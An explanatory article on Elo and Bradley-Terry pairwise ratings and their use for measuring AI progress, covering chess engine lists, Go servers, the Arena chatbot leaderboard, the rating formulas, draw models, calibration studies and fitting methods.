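# Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings as measures of AI progress over time

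## What a pairwise rating is and where AI ratings come from

A pairwise rating is a numerical estimate of a player's strength based on results against other players. Chess federations have rated people this way for decades. In December 2026 Magnus Carlsen led the world list with 2804 points, 12 ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura, as ChessBase reported in *FIDE ratings* (2026). Hobbyists and laboratories apply the same methods to chess and Go programs, and since 2023 a public website has applied them to chatbots, using people's votes in place of games. Some of these records span decades, with new systems still being added, so people often use them to measure AI progress.

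### Players who never all meet

Suppose forty chess players spend a season at different tournaments. Some play fifty games and some play five, and most pairs never play each other. Percentage scores are a poor guide to who is strongest, because a player who scores 70% against beginners may be weaker than one who scores 40% against masters. There is also no written exam that all forty could take instead.

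A rating system corrects each result for the opponent's strength. It estimates that strength from the opponent's results against other players, so it has to calculate all the strengths together. This puts two players who have never met on the same scale, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. A *player* is anything that receives a rating, such as a person, a chess program on a particular computer, or a chatbot at a particular setting. The *pool* is the set of players whose results go into the same calculation.

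Chatbots pose the same problem. In April 2023 LMSYS, a research group centred on the University of California, Berkeley, opened a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. In its launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS wrote that it wanted a ranking that could handle many models without plenty of data on every pair, place a new model after relatively few trials, and put all the models in a single order. The table shows the ratings from the site's first week, which are based on about 4,700 votes. The last column shows the ranks of the same nine models on 22 November 2026, when the site, now called Arena (2026), ranked 427 models.

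| Model | Maker | Rating, 1 May 2023 | Place among 427, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna 13B | LMSYS | 1169 | 393 |
| Koala 13B | Berkeley | 1082 | 415 |
| OpenAssistant Pythia 12B | LAION | 1065 | 422 |
| Alpaca 13B | Stanford | 1008 | 416 |
| ChatGLM 6B | Tsinghua University | 985 | 423 |
| FastChat-T5 3B | LMSYS | 951 | 424 |
| Dolly 2.0 12B | Databricks | 944 | 425 |
| LLaMA 13B | Meta | 932 | 426 |
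| StableLM Tuned Alpha 7B | Stability AI | 858 | 427 |

Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave each prediction unchanged. A difference predicts an *expected score*, which is a player's average result when a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Vicuna's lead of 87 points over Koala gives it an expected score of about 0.62, by a formula that the next section derives. That could mean 62 wins and 38 losses in a hundred contests, or 50 wins, 24 draws and 26 losses. Dolly led StableLM by 86 points, so its expected score against StableLM is almost the same, although both were rated far below Vicuna.

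The only change in the order of the nine models in three and a half years is that Alpaca has passed the OpenAssistant model. Vicuna led the first table, and 392 models added since then now rank above it.

### Zermelo, Bradley and Terry, and Elo

The mathematics of pairwise ratings began in 1929, when Ernst Zermelo published a way to rank players in a chess tournament where not everyone had played everyone. He gave each player a strength, set the odds of a win equal to the ratio of the two players' strengths, and looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable. This is called the Bradley-Terry model after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who arrived at it independently in 1952, as Kovuru and Jannu (2026) note in *CoArena*, which describes a rating site for AI agents that operate a computer. Bradley and Terry had in mind experiments in which judges compare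 items two at a time. A vote between two chatbots is much more like those experiments than like a chess game.

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess player, designed a rating system for the United States Chess Federation that officials could update by hand. The federation adopted it in 1960, and FIDE, the international federation, followed in 1970. Players gain points when they score better than expected and lose points when they score worse, so officials don't have to recalculate everyone's rating after each event.

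The name "Elo" now refers to both this updating procedure and the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The press often confuses the two. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the research paper about Arena, reports that the site started with Elo updating and then switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model because that gives better statistical estimates. A chatbot's "Elo score" today is therefore usually a Bradley-Terry estimate on the Elo scale familiar from chess.

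### Chess engine lists

An engine list is a rating list whose pool consists of chess engines, which are programs that play chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has kept one since 1984, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. Each contest is a game at tournament speed, and testers try to play 20 games between each pair they match. SSDF explained in the mid-1990s that members ran the games at home on their own machines, and that it refused results from anyone with a commercial interest in computer chess. By the end of 1994, 132 testers had played over 40,000 games. The busiest usually ran three games at once, on six computers.

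The rules of chess determine the result, so it doesn't depend on anyone's taste, although testers do stop games that are plainly lost. The time limit in the mid-1990s was 40 moves in two hours, and *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020) still gives that figure, followed by an hour for each further 20 moves.

Because hardware has changed over time, SSDF treats the same program on two different computers as two players. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), which draws on 162,991 games by 435 computers, the engine Arasan 23.4 is rated 3524 on an eight-core machine and 3439 on an older one. The newer machine seems to add about 85 points, though the two ratings are based on only 160 and 361 games.

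Ratings based on few games can be off by dozens of points. In 1989, SSDF rated a chess computer called Mephisto Polgar at 2057 ± 57 after 94 games. After 1,693 games, its rating was 1973 ± 17. SSDF warned that even two equal programs can produce a 28–12 result in one series of 40 games and 12–28 in the next. It told readers to attach no significance to differences of 10 or 20 points.

CCRL, a volunteer group that has tested engines since 2005, holds different conditions constant. Its main list gives engines the equivalent of 15 minutes for 40 moves on an Intel i7-4770K processor. Each tester measures how fast Stockfish 10 runs on their computer and adjusts the time limit to match, so slower computers get more time. CCRL also replaces each engine's own library of opening moves with a general one of at most 12 moves a side. Engines may not learn from one game to the next or compute during the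 opponent's turn.

SSDF lets engines use private opening libraries and think on the opponent's time. Its ratings therefore roughly describe the whole product as a buyer would use it, while CCRL's come closer to describing the engine's calculation alone. An engine that appears on both lists is thus not quite the same player on each. Both groups avoid matches between engines more than about 400 points apart, because the result is so nearly certain that it adds little information.

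A rating depends heavily on its pool and conditions. CCRL, for example, keeps separate lists for chess variants that shuffle the starting position. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in one variant, Fischer random, and 3829 in another, Chess324. The 264-point gap does not mean the engine is weaker at Chess324, because the lists have different opponents, games and starting points for the scale, and no common reference links them. For the same reason, subtracting Carlsen's 2804 from Stockfish's 4093 gives a figure with no clear meaning.

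These lists can grow very large with very little labour because the games run automatically. In February 2026, the Fischer random list alone held 808,907 games between 562 programs, and CCRL (2026) credits all the games to two testers.

### Go servers and laboratory matches

Go programs have earned ratings on internet servers since the 2000s. The Computer Go Server pairs the programs that log in, referees their games and updates their ratings as results arrive. Other servers let programs play people, which puts programs and people in the same rating pool. Each contest is a game of Go decided by the final score, and the server sets the board size, scoring rules and thinking time.

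The best-known Go ratings, however, come from laboratories' own matches. In 2016 DeepMind rated its program AlphaGo by running a tournament between several versions of it and the strongest other Go programs at the time. Such a tournament can have time limits and rules as strict as those of any engine list, but the laboratory chooses the opponents and the hardware, and outsiders generally cannot add a player or replay the games.

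### Voting on Arena

On Arena, a contest is a conversation in which a visitor types a prompt and two models answer side by side. The visitor can vote for one answer, choose "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting until a preference forms. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, and it doesn't suggest prompts. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns in the data up to January 2024 that Chiang and colleagues describe. They exclude conversations that contain the name of a model or its maker, because a voter who knows which model is which may be voting on reputation.

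The judges are whoever visits the site, and there is no answer key. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise votes for this reason. It is hard to get tens of thousands of strangers to mean the same thing by a score of seven out of ten, but each of them can say which of two answers is better.

Much less stays constant on Arena than on an engine list. The procedure and the anonymity stay the same, but the prompts differ in every contest and the voters change from month to month. A model stays the same only if it is a frozen model, a version that does not change after release. Many entries are frozen models with a date in their name, such as "GPT-4 (0314)" for the version of 14 March 2023.

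By January 2024, Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people. In November 2026, its main list, for text conversations, was based on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a rating of 1527, seven points ahead of the next model. New models are added often. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records Claude Haiku 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro each joining at least one list within a three-day period in October.

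*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper otherwise critical of Arena, calls it the "de facto standard" for comparing generative models. By June 2026 Arena had annualized revenue of $100 million, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. It earns this money by selling model developers and other companies detailed analyses based on its users' judgments, so its customers include the kind of company it ranks.

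### Ratings compared with fixed tests

The usual alternative is a fixed test: a set of questions with known answers, on which a model scores some percentage. Such a test has a top. Once two models both answer nearly everything correctly, the test can no longer tell them apart, and a third model that is far better than either will look about the same. A pairwise rating has no fixed maximum, because a new player can always beat the old leader. If it does so more often than not, its rating settles above the leader's, however high that was. In May 2023 a version of the engine Lc0 became the first program to pass 3600 on SSDF's list, with a rating of 3610 after 297 games, and nothing in the method makes 3600 or 4600 a last stop. (Whether contests between very strong players still reveal who is stronger is another matter, and in chess, with its many draws, a serious one.)

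Fixed tests have other weaknesses. Their questions can leak into the text used to train new models, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Many things people want from a chatbot have no single right answer. Kovuru and Jannu add that a test measures the work people wanted done when it was written, and that its marking scheme reflects its author's idea of success. On a live site, the prompt may be only minutes old, and the person who wrote it judges the answer.

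Both papers come from people who run such sites, so they have a stake in the argument, but their points about leaked questions and the ceiling hold regardless. Kovuru and Jannu also concede that fixed tests are more reproducible. Anyone with the questions can give the same test again next year and compare the two scores directly.

Ratings from different years can't be compared directly, because the pool of players changes. SSDF pointed out early that if computers play only each other, their ratings are valid only among those computers. So its members played several hundred tournament games between computers and people to calibrate the list against Swedish human ratings. Meaningful games against people became harder to arrange as the programs improved.

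## Turning a rating gap into a win probability

In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that player A beats player B equal the ratio of their strengths, a/b, so A wins with probability a/(a + b). If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, A should win three contests out of four.

Rating lists publish a logarithm of strength. On the Elo scale, a rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the player's strength, plus a constant that is the same for everybody. Subtracting one rating from another removes the constant and leaves

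gap = 400 × log10(a/b)

so the odds a/b equal 10^(gap/400). Odds of x to 1 are the same as a probability of x/(x + 1), which gives the standard formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The formula also works backwards. If a player scores a share p against an opponent, the gap that would predict this score is

gap = 400 × log10(p/(1 − p))

Vicuna's 87-point lead over Koala, for example, gives odds of 10^(87/400), or about 1.65 to 1, and therefore an expected score of 1.65/2.65, or 0.62. The next table shows the same calculation for other gaps. Its last column uses the normal curve that Elo first chose.

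| Gap | Odds | Expected score | Expected score, normal curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% | 51.4% |
| 25 | 1.15 to 1 | 53.6% | 53.5% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57.1% | 57.0% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% | 63.8% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 92.1% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% | 99.8% |

A small rating lead makes very little difference in a single contest. Carlsen's 12-point lead over Caruana gives him an expected score of 51.7%, and Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead on Arena gives it 51.0%. When two competitors are rated almost equally, each additional point of lead adds about a seventh of a percentage point to the leader's expected score.

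Near 100%, small differences in score correspond to large differences in rating. Moving from 99% to 99.5% takes 121 points, compared with 3.5 points for moving from 50% to 50.5%. The formula gives no finite gap for a player who wins every contest, because it divides by zero.

### Adding gaps multiplies odds

Suppose A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200. The higher-rated player's odds of winning are 3.16 to 1 in each pair. A leads C by 400 points, so A's odds of beating C are 10 to 1, which is 3.16 × 3.16. The odds multiply when rating gaps are added because the scale is logarithmic. A gain of 120 points doubles the odds anywhere on the scale.

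Real players sometimes break this rule, but long records of progress depend on it. If each year's best program is rated 100 points above the previous year's, it should score 64% against that program. After four years the newest program is a 10 to 1 favorite over the first, and after eight years a 100 to 1 favorite. Testers avoid such lopsided matches, so a large gap across many years is usually a sum of small ones. If each small gap is slightly overestimated, those errors accumulate in the total.

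### Why 400, and why this curve

The number 400 comes from an older American rating system. By 1950 the US chess federation treated 200 points as the width of one class of player, according to the University at Buffalo's lecture notes for *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024). On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a gap of half a unit gives the stronger player an expected score of 76%, close to a convenient 75%. Setting half a unit equal to one 200-point class makes a whole unit 400 points.

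A rating list that used 1,000 in place of 400 would make the same predictions, but its gaps would be two and a half times as wide. Chatbot researchers keep the 400 used in chess. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French chatbot arena, and *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) both fit the model in natural logarithms and then multiply by 400/ln(10), so one unit of the fitted model becomes about 174 points. The first centres its ratings on 1,000 and the second on 1,500.

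The shape of the curve reflects an assumption about how players perform. Elo assumed that a player's performance in each game is normally distributed around their rating, with a standard deviation of 200 points. The difference between two such performances has a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or 282.84, and the stronger player's expected score is the probability that this difference is in their favour. In an example from Elo's *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978), quoted by a Stack Exchange contributor, a 160-point gap is 0.566 standard deviations, which gives an expected score of 71.43%. The Bradley-Terry formula, which uses a logistic curve, gives 71.53%.

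Nobody could tell those two predictions apart by looking at game results. The curves differ noticeably only at wide rating gaps, where the normal curve predicts a lower score for the weaker player. At a gap of 800 rating points, it predicts that the weaker player will score about 1 point in 430 games, compared with 1 in 101 on the logistic curve. Weaker chess players won more often than Elo's original model predicted, which Plus magazine gives as the reason modern versions use the logistic curve.

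FIDE never fully switched from the normal curve to the logistic curve. Its official table gives expected scores of 96%, 98% and 100% for gaps of 500, 600 and 750 points, according to Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*. Those are the normal curve's values after rounding, while the logistic curve gives 95%, 97% and 99%.

### Draws

The Bradley-Terry model does not include draws. Berg points out in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* that when each draw counts as half a win, the formula predicts a score, not the chance of winning.

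A 70-point rating gap gives the higher-rated player an expected score of 60%. That player can win anywhere from 20 of 100 contests, if the other 80 are drawn, to 60, if none are drawn. The probability of a win is the expected score minus half the probability of a draw, so anyone who knows the draw rate can calculate it.

Draw rates vary a good deal with the level of play. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, fitted formulas for wins, draws and losses to 7.67 million games registered with FIDE. The draw rate was 22% in games where the two players' ratings averaged 1800 and 40% where they averaged 2400. By Milvang's formulas, a player rated 1900 who has the white pieces against one rated 1700 wins 68% of the time, draws 20% and loses 12%. For a 2500 player with White against a 2300 player, the figures are 60%, 33% and 7%. Both favourites lead by 200 points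 and their expected scores are close, at 78% and 76%, but the stronger favourite wins less often and also loses less often. (Frequent draws also squeeze the gaps themselves at the top of a list.)

Predicting draws takes at least one extra parameter. In 1967 Rao and Kupper treated a draw as a difference too small to notice: a player wins only by outperforming the opponent by more than some threshold. In terms of strengths,

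chance that A wins = a / (a + νb)

chance that B wins = b / (νa + b)

and the remainder is the chance of a draw. The parameter ν is at least 1, and setting it to exactly 1 removes draws. In effect, each player has to beat an opponent ν times as strong as the real one.

In 1970, Davidson instead gave the draw its own weight. A win for A has weight a, a win for B has weight b, and a draw has weight ν√(ab). The chance of each outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all three. Draws are again most likely between equals, because √(ab) is largest relative to a + b when a = b. Wins and losses stay in the ratio a to b, as they would without draws.

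The next table uses ν = 2 for Rao-Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson, so that in both models equally rated players win a third of their games, draw a third and lose a third. The cells give the stronger player's wins, draws and losses per hundred games.

| Model | Equal strengths | 200 points apart | 400 points apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rao-Kupper | 33–33–33 | 61–25–14 | 83–12–5 |
| Davidson | 33–33–33 | 53–30–17 | 71–22–7 |

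For a 400-point gap, Rao-Kupper predicts a score of 89% and Davidson 82%, compared with 90.9% from the plain formula. The conversion table above therefore doesn't apply to gaps from these two models, even if they are reported on the Elo scale.

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, tried both models on Arena's votes up to September 2024. Ties make up 20.4% of the 1,374,996 votes analysed in the paper, but over a third of Arena's data according to their conference slides. The lower figure may leave out "both are bad" votes.

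With a single ν for the whole pool, both models predicted ties badly. Their errors on ties were more than 10% in the paper, and 10–20% for Rao-Kupper in the slides. A single parameter implies that all evenly matched pairs of chatbots tie at the same rate, but in the votes some pairs tied far more often than others. Ameli and colleagues therefore gave each pair its own threshold, the sum of contributions from the two chatbots.

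They report that this cut the errors on ties by "two orders of magnitude", but that figure describes how well the model fits votes it has already seen. When they trained on 90% of the data and predicted the rest, the typical error in Rao-Kupper's tie counts fell by about half, from 67 votes per pair to 32. A larger version, with 2,709 parameters for 3,455 pairs, had an error of 66. The order of the chatbots barely changed across 30 versions of the models, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between any two rankings, where 1 means the same order. So counting ties as half wins is adequate for ranking chatbots, but much less so for predicting the next vote.

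### Do real results follow the curve?

A curve is *calibrated* if players with an expected score of 76% actually score 76%. In *The Elo rating system*, the statistician Jeff Sonas (2011) compared expected and actual scores in 1.54 million games from FIDE's records, played between October 2007 and August 2010. Favourites scored less than expected. With a 240-point lead, they were expected to score 80% but scored 76%, the expected score for a 200-point lead. The same ratio held across the data, so a published gap of 60 points behaved like one of 50. The logistic curve fitted well once Sonas shrank every gap by a sixth.

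The ratings were therefore too spread out, and the problem got worse. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024), which covers the previous five years of games, found that players with a 200-point lead scored only 68%, the score the formula gives for a 131-point lead. Players rated near 1000 scored 19% against opponents near 1400, instead of the expected 8%. Between 1000 and 2000, real differences in strength were about 60% of the published ones. Sonas attributed most of the problem to the way FIDE calculated newcomers' first ratings. In March 2024, FIDE raised every rating below 2000 to compress the 1000–2000 range from 1,000 points to 600.

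Measurement error can produce the same pattern on any list. A player near the top is there through both strength and luck, so their next results will tend to be a little worse than the rating predicts.

Very wide gaps are harder to check, partly because FIDE long treated any gap above 400 points as exactly 400. Under this rule, the expected score never exceeded 92%. In the data from 2007 to 2010, favourites who led by 700 to 900 points scored between 98% and 100%, so they gained rating points for playing at their normal level. That may have helped widen the spread of ratings. But the 92% expected score could also be too high. ChessBase's *What's Wrong With the Elo System?* reports that the stronger side scored 86.6% in 22,150 games from 2017 to 2019 between players rated in the 1900s and players rated in the 1400s.

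FIDE dropped the rule for players above 2650 in October 2025. Sonas described to Friedel 199 games from 2022 and 2023 in which players rated 2600 to 2799 faced opponents rated below 2000. The favourites scored 96.5%. The logistic formula gives that score for a gap of 576 points, but every actual gap was above 600. With so few games, two or three more or fewer upsets would change the 576-point estimate considerably.

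Berg checked the formula on 2.1 million games between people rated at least 2000 and on nearly 100,000 CCRL games between engines rated above 2900. Human underdogs did somewhat better than predicted, but among engines the favourites did. Sonas's correction for people therefore can't be applied to engines. Berg also found that having the white pieces was worth about 35 points to people and 39 to engines. The formula ignores this advantage, which averages out only if both players get White equally often.

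For chatbots, the best evidence comes from *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), which used 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. The paper took pairs of models with at least three opponents in common and estimated each rating gap twice, once from the votes between the two models and once from their votes against the shared opponents. If the formula holds, the two estimates agree on average, and a line fitted through them has a slope of 1. For models with no family connection, the slope was 0.99. So for these models, users' votes on their own prompts fit the formula better than FIDE's games did in the years that Sonas studied.

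The fit was worse for related models, with a slope of 1.10 for models from the same laboratory, 1.23 for different sizes of the same model and 1.28 for different versions of one model. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, equivalent to a gap of 105 rating points, while their results against other models implied 60.3%, or 73 points. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that two similar models share most of their quirks, so a vote depends on the few things that differ. Averaged over all related pairs, a published gap of 100 points should have been about 109.

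That error is small, but it affects a comparison people often want to make, between a laboratory's new model and its old one. Direct votes between the two models avoid the error. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 such votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within roughly three percentage points.

The share of votes implied by a gap between chatbot ratings also depends on whether the ratings are adjusted for style. *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates models from its own voters' choices, equates a 100-point gap with 64% of the votes between two models when their answers do not differ in style. Arena's default list has made the same kind of adjustment since May 2025. If one model writes longer, more heavily formatted answers, its actual share of the votes can be higher than its adjusted rating predicts.

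### What a gap leaves out

Even a perfectly calibrated rating gap predicts only how often one side wins, not by how much. A vote for a slightly clearer sentence counts as much as a vote for the only correct answer, and in chess a narrow endgame win counts as much as a mate in twenty moves. Odds of 10 to 1 therefore don't mean a model is ten times as good. A model that was only slightly better than its rival, but on every prompt and in a way every voter noticed, would win every vote, and its measured lead would grow without limit.

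The gap also doesn't show which kinds of prompts the wins come from. A chatbot that gives slightly better answers on all kinds of prompts might win 64% of its votes against last year's version, a lead of 100 points. Another might always beat last year's version on mathematics, which makes up 28% of the prompts, and split the votes evenly on everything else. Its wins on mathematics would be 28% of all votes and its wins on the rest 36%, which also adds up to 64% and a 100-point lead. A mathematician would gain much more from the second chatbot than a novelist would. If the share of mathematics prompts doubled, the second chatbot's lead would rise to 220 points without any change in either model.

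## Computing ratings from a record of results

Rating lists compute ratings from results in two main ways. Elo updating adjusts the two players' ratings after each game and then discards the game. A Bradley-Terry fit uses the whole record each time to find the ratings that best explain it.

### Elo updating

After each game, both players' ratings change by the same rule:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected score)

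The organisers choose the value of K. Suppose K is 20 and a player rated 1500 plays one rated 1600. The lower-rated player's expected score is 0.36, so a win raises their rating by 20 × (1 − 0.36) = 12.8 points. A draw raises it by 2.8 points and a loss lowers it by 7.2. If both players have the same K, the opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction.

If the two ratings are right, these gains and losses cancel out over many games. If the lower-rated player is as strong as the opponent, that player scores 50% and at first gains an average of 2.8 points a game. The gain shrinks as the two ratings get closer.

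A larger K corrects rating errors faster but makes the rating react more to luck. Chess organisers commonly use 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices, according to *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023). If a player of constant strength always meets equally strong opponents with correct ratings, it takes about 15 games to halve a modest error in the player's starting rating with K = 32, and about 30 with K = 16. But chance wins and losses keep moving the rating, so its typical error settles at over 50 points for K = 32 and nearly 40 for K = 16, and further games don't reduce it. Arena calls this both the benefit and the drawback of such a score, because it follows changes in a player's strength but never converges when that strength is fixed.

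One compromise is to lower K as a player's record grows. Kovuru and Jannu start K at 48 for new AI agents and lower it towards 12, with K falling below 30 after an agent's thirtieth contest.

Elo ratings also depend on the order of the games. Suppose A and B both start at 1500 with K = 32, and A wins the first ten games and then loses the next ten. Each has won ten games, but A finishes at about 1435 and B at about 1565. If A had lost the first ten and won the last ten, A would have finished about 130 points ahead. This might be reasonable for people, since recent games are better evidence of their current form. If the players are programs that never change, the gap reflects only the order in which the games happened to be scheduled.

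Elo updating also wastes information. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, gives the example of two newcomers who play many games, but only against each other. If one of them then does well against established players, the other is probably also stronger than it seemed, but Elo updating leaves its rating unchanged.

### The Bradley-Terry fit

Any proposed set of ratings implies a probability for each result in the record. If the contests are independent, multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of the whole record, which statisticians call the likelihood of the ratings. A Bradley-Terry fit chooses the ratings with the highest likelihood. In practice, programs add logarithms instead of multiplying tiny numbers:

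log-likelihood = sum, over all contests, of ln[winner's strength / (winner's strength + loser's strength)]

Suppose A, B and C play ten games per pair. A beats B 7–3, B beats C 7–3, and A beats C 8–2.

| Pair | Actual result | Gap implied by that result alone | Fitted gap | Result predicted by the fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 7–3 | 147 | 131 | 6.8–3.2 |
| B and C | 7–3 | 147 | 131 | 6.8–3.2 |
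| A and C | 8–2 | 241 | 263 | 8.2–1.8 |

The three results don't quite agree. The first two imply that A is 294 points stronger than C, but the games between A and C imply only 241. The best fit is a compromise, with ratings of 131 for A, 0 for B and −131 for C. These ratings make the record about 35 times as probable as equal ratings would. At the best fit, each player's predicted total of wins equals the actual total. For example, A's predicted 6.8 wins against B and 8.2 against C add up to the 15 games A won.

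A simple procedure that Zermelo already knew finds these ratings. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, gives it as a rule to repeat until the numbers stop changing:

new strength = wins / sum, over opponents, of [games against that opponent / (own strength + opponent's strength)]

A, B and C all start with a strength of 1. The first round gives A a strength of 15/(10/2 + 10/2) = 1.5, B 1.0 and C 0.5. The second round gives 1.67, 0.94 and 0.43. Eventually A is 2.13 times as strong as B, and B is 2.13 times as strong as C. A ratio of 2.13 is a gap of 131 points on the Elo scale.

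The same calculation is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Each contest is a row with +1 in the first player's column, −1 in the second player's column and 0 in the others. The outcome is whether the first player won. The best-fitting weights are the ratings, in units of about 174 points. Statisticians can therefore use ordinary software and add columns for other influences on the result, such as who played White or which answer was longer. Arena enters a tie as half a win and half a loss.

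Kovuru and Jannu show that the Elo update is a single small gradient-ascent step on this same likelihood, using only the latest contest. Both methods use the same model of how strength produces results. The fit finds the ratings that maximize the likelihood, while Elo updating produces ratings that fluctuate around them.

However, the fit assumes that each player's strength is constant, so it gives a ten-year-old game as much weight as yesterday's. This helps with a frozen model or one version of a chess engine on fixed hardware, because every old result is still evidence about the same player. For a person who has improved by 300 points, the fit gives something like a career average, and it also misrates the opponents who played that person early or late.

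### Arena's switch in December 2023

Arena first computed its ratings with Elo updates, and they varied considerably. Its team tried to find a value of K that would keep ratings stable but let new models rise quickly. The team then settled on shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders, running the Elo update through each and combining the results.

Boubdir and colleagues used simulated votes to test how much Elo ratings depend on the order of results. They generated 1,000 results between two models, shuffled their order many times, and ran the Elo update through each order. The ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60% of the time, but when the models were nearly equal, either could finish ahead depending on the order, especially with a high K. Votes on real answers to 400 prompts showed the same pattern. The ranking of two Dolly models with a 51–49 split was volatile,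 while the ratings of two Flan models with a 64–36 split stayed clearly apart. They recommend averaging ratings over at least 100 orders.

Averaging doesn't correct the error that arises when K is too small for the length of the record. In another of their simulations, A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time. With K = 1, the average over 100 orders put C at 1361 and B at 1343, even though B beat C more often than not. B had lost many points to A, and the rating of C, which played only B, had not yet fallen to match. With K = 16, B was ahead, 1341 to 1333.

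Reshuffling the votes also can't make up for having too few of them. If one model's true win rate against another is 51%, it will still lose the majority in about a quarter of samples of 1,000 votes, and reshuffling such a sample doesn't change its misleading total.

In December 2023, when it had collected over 130,000 votes on more than 40 models, Arena replaced Elo updating with a Bradley-Terry fit. Chiang and colleagues gave two reasons why the methods of chess federations did not suit chatbots. Arena holds the full history of votes in one place, so it doesn't need a rule that officials can apply locally. And most of its models don't change, so there is no reason to give recent votes extra weight.

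Both methods gave very similar average ratings and almost the same rankings, but the error margins differed more. The earlier margins were too wide because they came from the spread of the 1,000 shuffled runs, which included the instability of the Elo update.

The new assumption also forced Arena to be stricter about what counted as one player. It had combined votes for two versions of GPT-4, released in March and June 2023. Rated separately, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. Chiang and colleagues considered three possible explanations: users really preferred the older version, the voters or their prompts had changed over the summer, or the older version had benefited from never meeting the newer models. They put the March version back on the site, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well. They also warned that companies can change the models behind their services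 without notice, so the assumption of constant strength can fail without outsiders knowing.

### When there is no finite answer

Some records have no best-fitting ratings. If a player has won every game, raising that player's strength always makes the record more probable, so the estimate goes to infinity. The same happens if one group of players has won every game against another group. If two groups have never played each other, the record can determine ratings within each group but not the gap between them.

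In 1957 Lester Ford proved that, once the zero of the scale is fixed, finite and unique ratings exist if and only if, for every way of dividing the players into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. A draw between the two groups satisfies the condition in both directions if it counts as half a win for each side.

The condition matters for long records of progress. If every chess engine released after 2015 had won every game against every engine released before 2015, the fit could not determine how large the improvement was. A list covering several decades needs some upsets or draws between neighbouring generations, but the oldest and newest engines don't need to play each other.

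The usual fix is a *prior*, an assumption about the ratings that the calculation combines with the results. A simple one gives every player one win and one loss against an imaginary opponent rated zero. A player with ten straight wins over opponents rated zero then has an effective record of 11–1 and a rating of 417. After a hundred straight wins, the rating is 802. Both ratings are finite, but how high they are depends largely on the imaginary loss.

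Coulom used a prior in BayesElo, a free program that computes ratings from files of chess games. Coulom's *Bayesian Elo Rating* compares BayesElo with an older program, Elostat. If A beats B once and neither plays anyone else, Elostat rates A 600 points above B, and it gives the same gap after ten straight wins. BayesElo gives a gap of 82 points after one win and 338 after ten, because its prior favours ratings that are close together until there are enough results to outweigh it.

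Elostat also treated games against many opponents as if they were all against one opponent of average rating. This makes ratings badly wrong when the opponents differ widely in strength. In the tenth WBEC Ridderkerk engine tournament, Elostat rated the engine NullMover 320 points above Natwarlal, although Natwarlal had scored 23.5 out of 32 in the promotion event where NullMover scored 12.5. BayesElo, which accounts for each opponent separately, rated Natwarlal 121 points above NullMover.

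Arena, like Kovuru and Jannu, uses a small penalty on extreme ratings, which is closely related to the prior. The penalty has almost no effect on a system with thousands of mixed results, but it almost entirely determines the rating of a new, unbeaten one. Kovuru and Jannu therefore withhold an agent's fitted rating until the agent has 30 contests.

### Letting strength change

A compromise between the two methods keeps every game but lets each player's strength vary over time. Coulom's *Whole-History Rating* (2008) gives a player a separate rating for each day they played, then finds the rating histories that best fit all the results without implausible jumps.

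The method assumes that a player's rating drifts at random, with a variance that grows in proportion to time, so it treats a large jump in a short time as implausible. In one run, Coulom set the variance at 60 points² per day, which makes a typical change about 150 points over a year and 20 points over a week. Setting it to zero keeps each player's strength constant, as in BayesElo.

Coulom applied Whole-History Rating to 10.8 million games between 213,426 players on KGS, an internet Go server. The players included his own Go program, Crazy Stone, which improved greatly during 2007 under a single account name. A model that assumed constant strength would have given the weak early versions and the strong later ones the same rating. With Whole-History Rating, the program's estimated rating rose over time, and its error bounds widened slowly while the program was inactive.

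Coulom also compared how often different methods predicted the winner of the next game, using 2.3 million KGS games that he had not used to tune them. Whole-History Rating was right 55.8% of the time, BayesElo 55.7% and Elo updating 55.1%. All the figures are low because the server tries to pair players of equal strength. Surprisingly, BayesElo, which uses all the games, did better on this server than Elo updating, which favours recent ones, even though many KGS players were beginners who improved quickly. Coulom suggests that the many experienced players probably outweighed the beginners.

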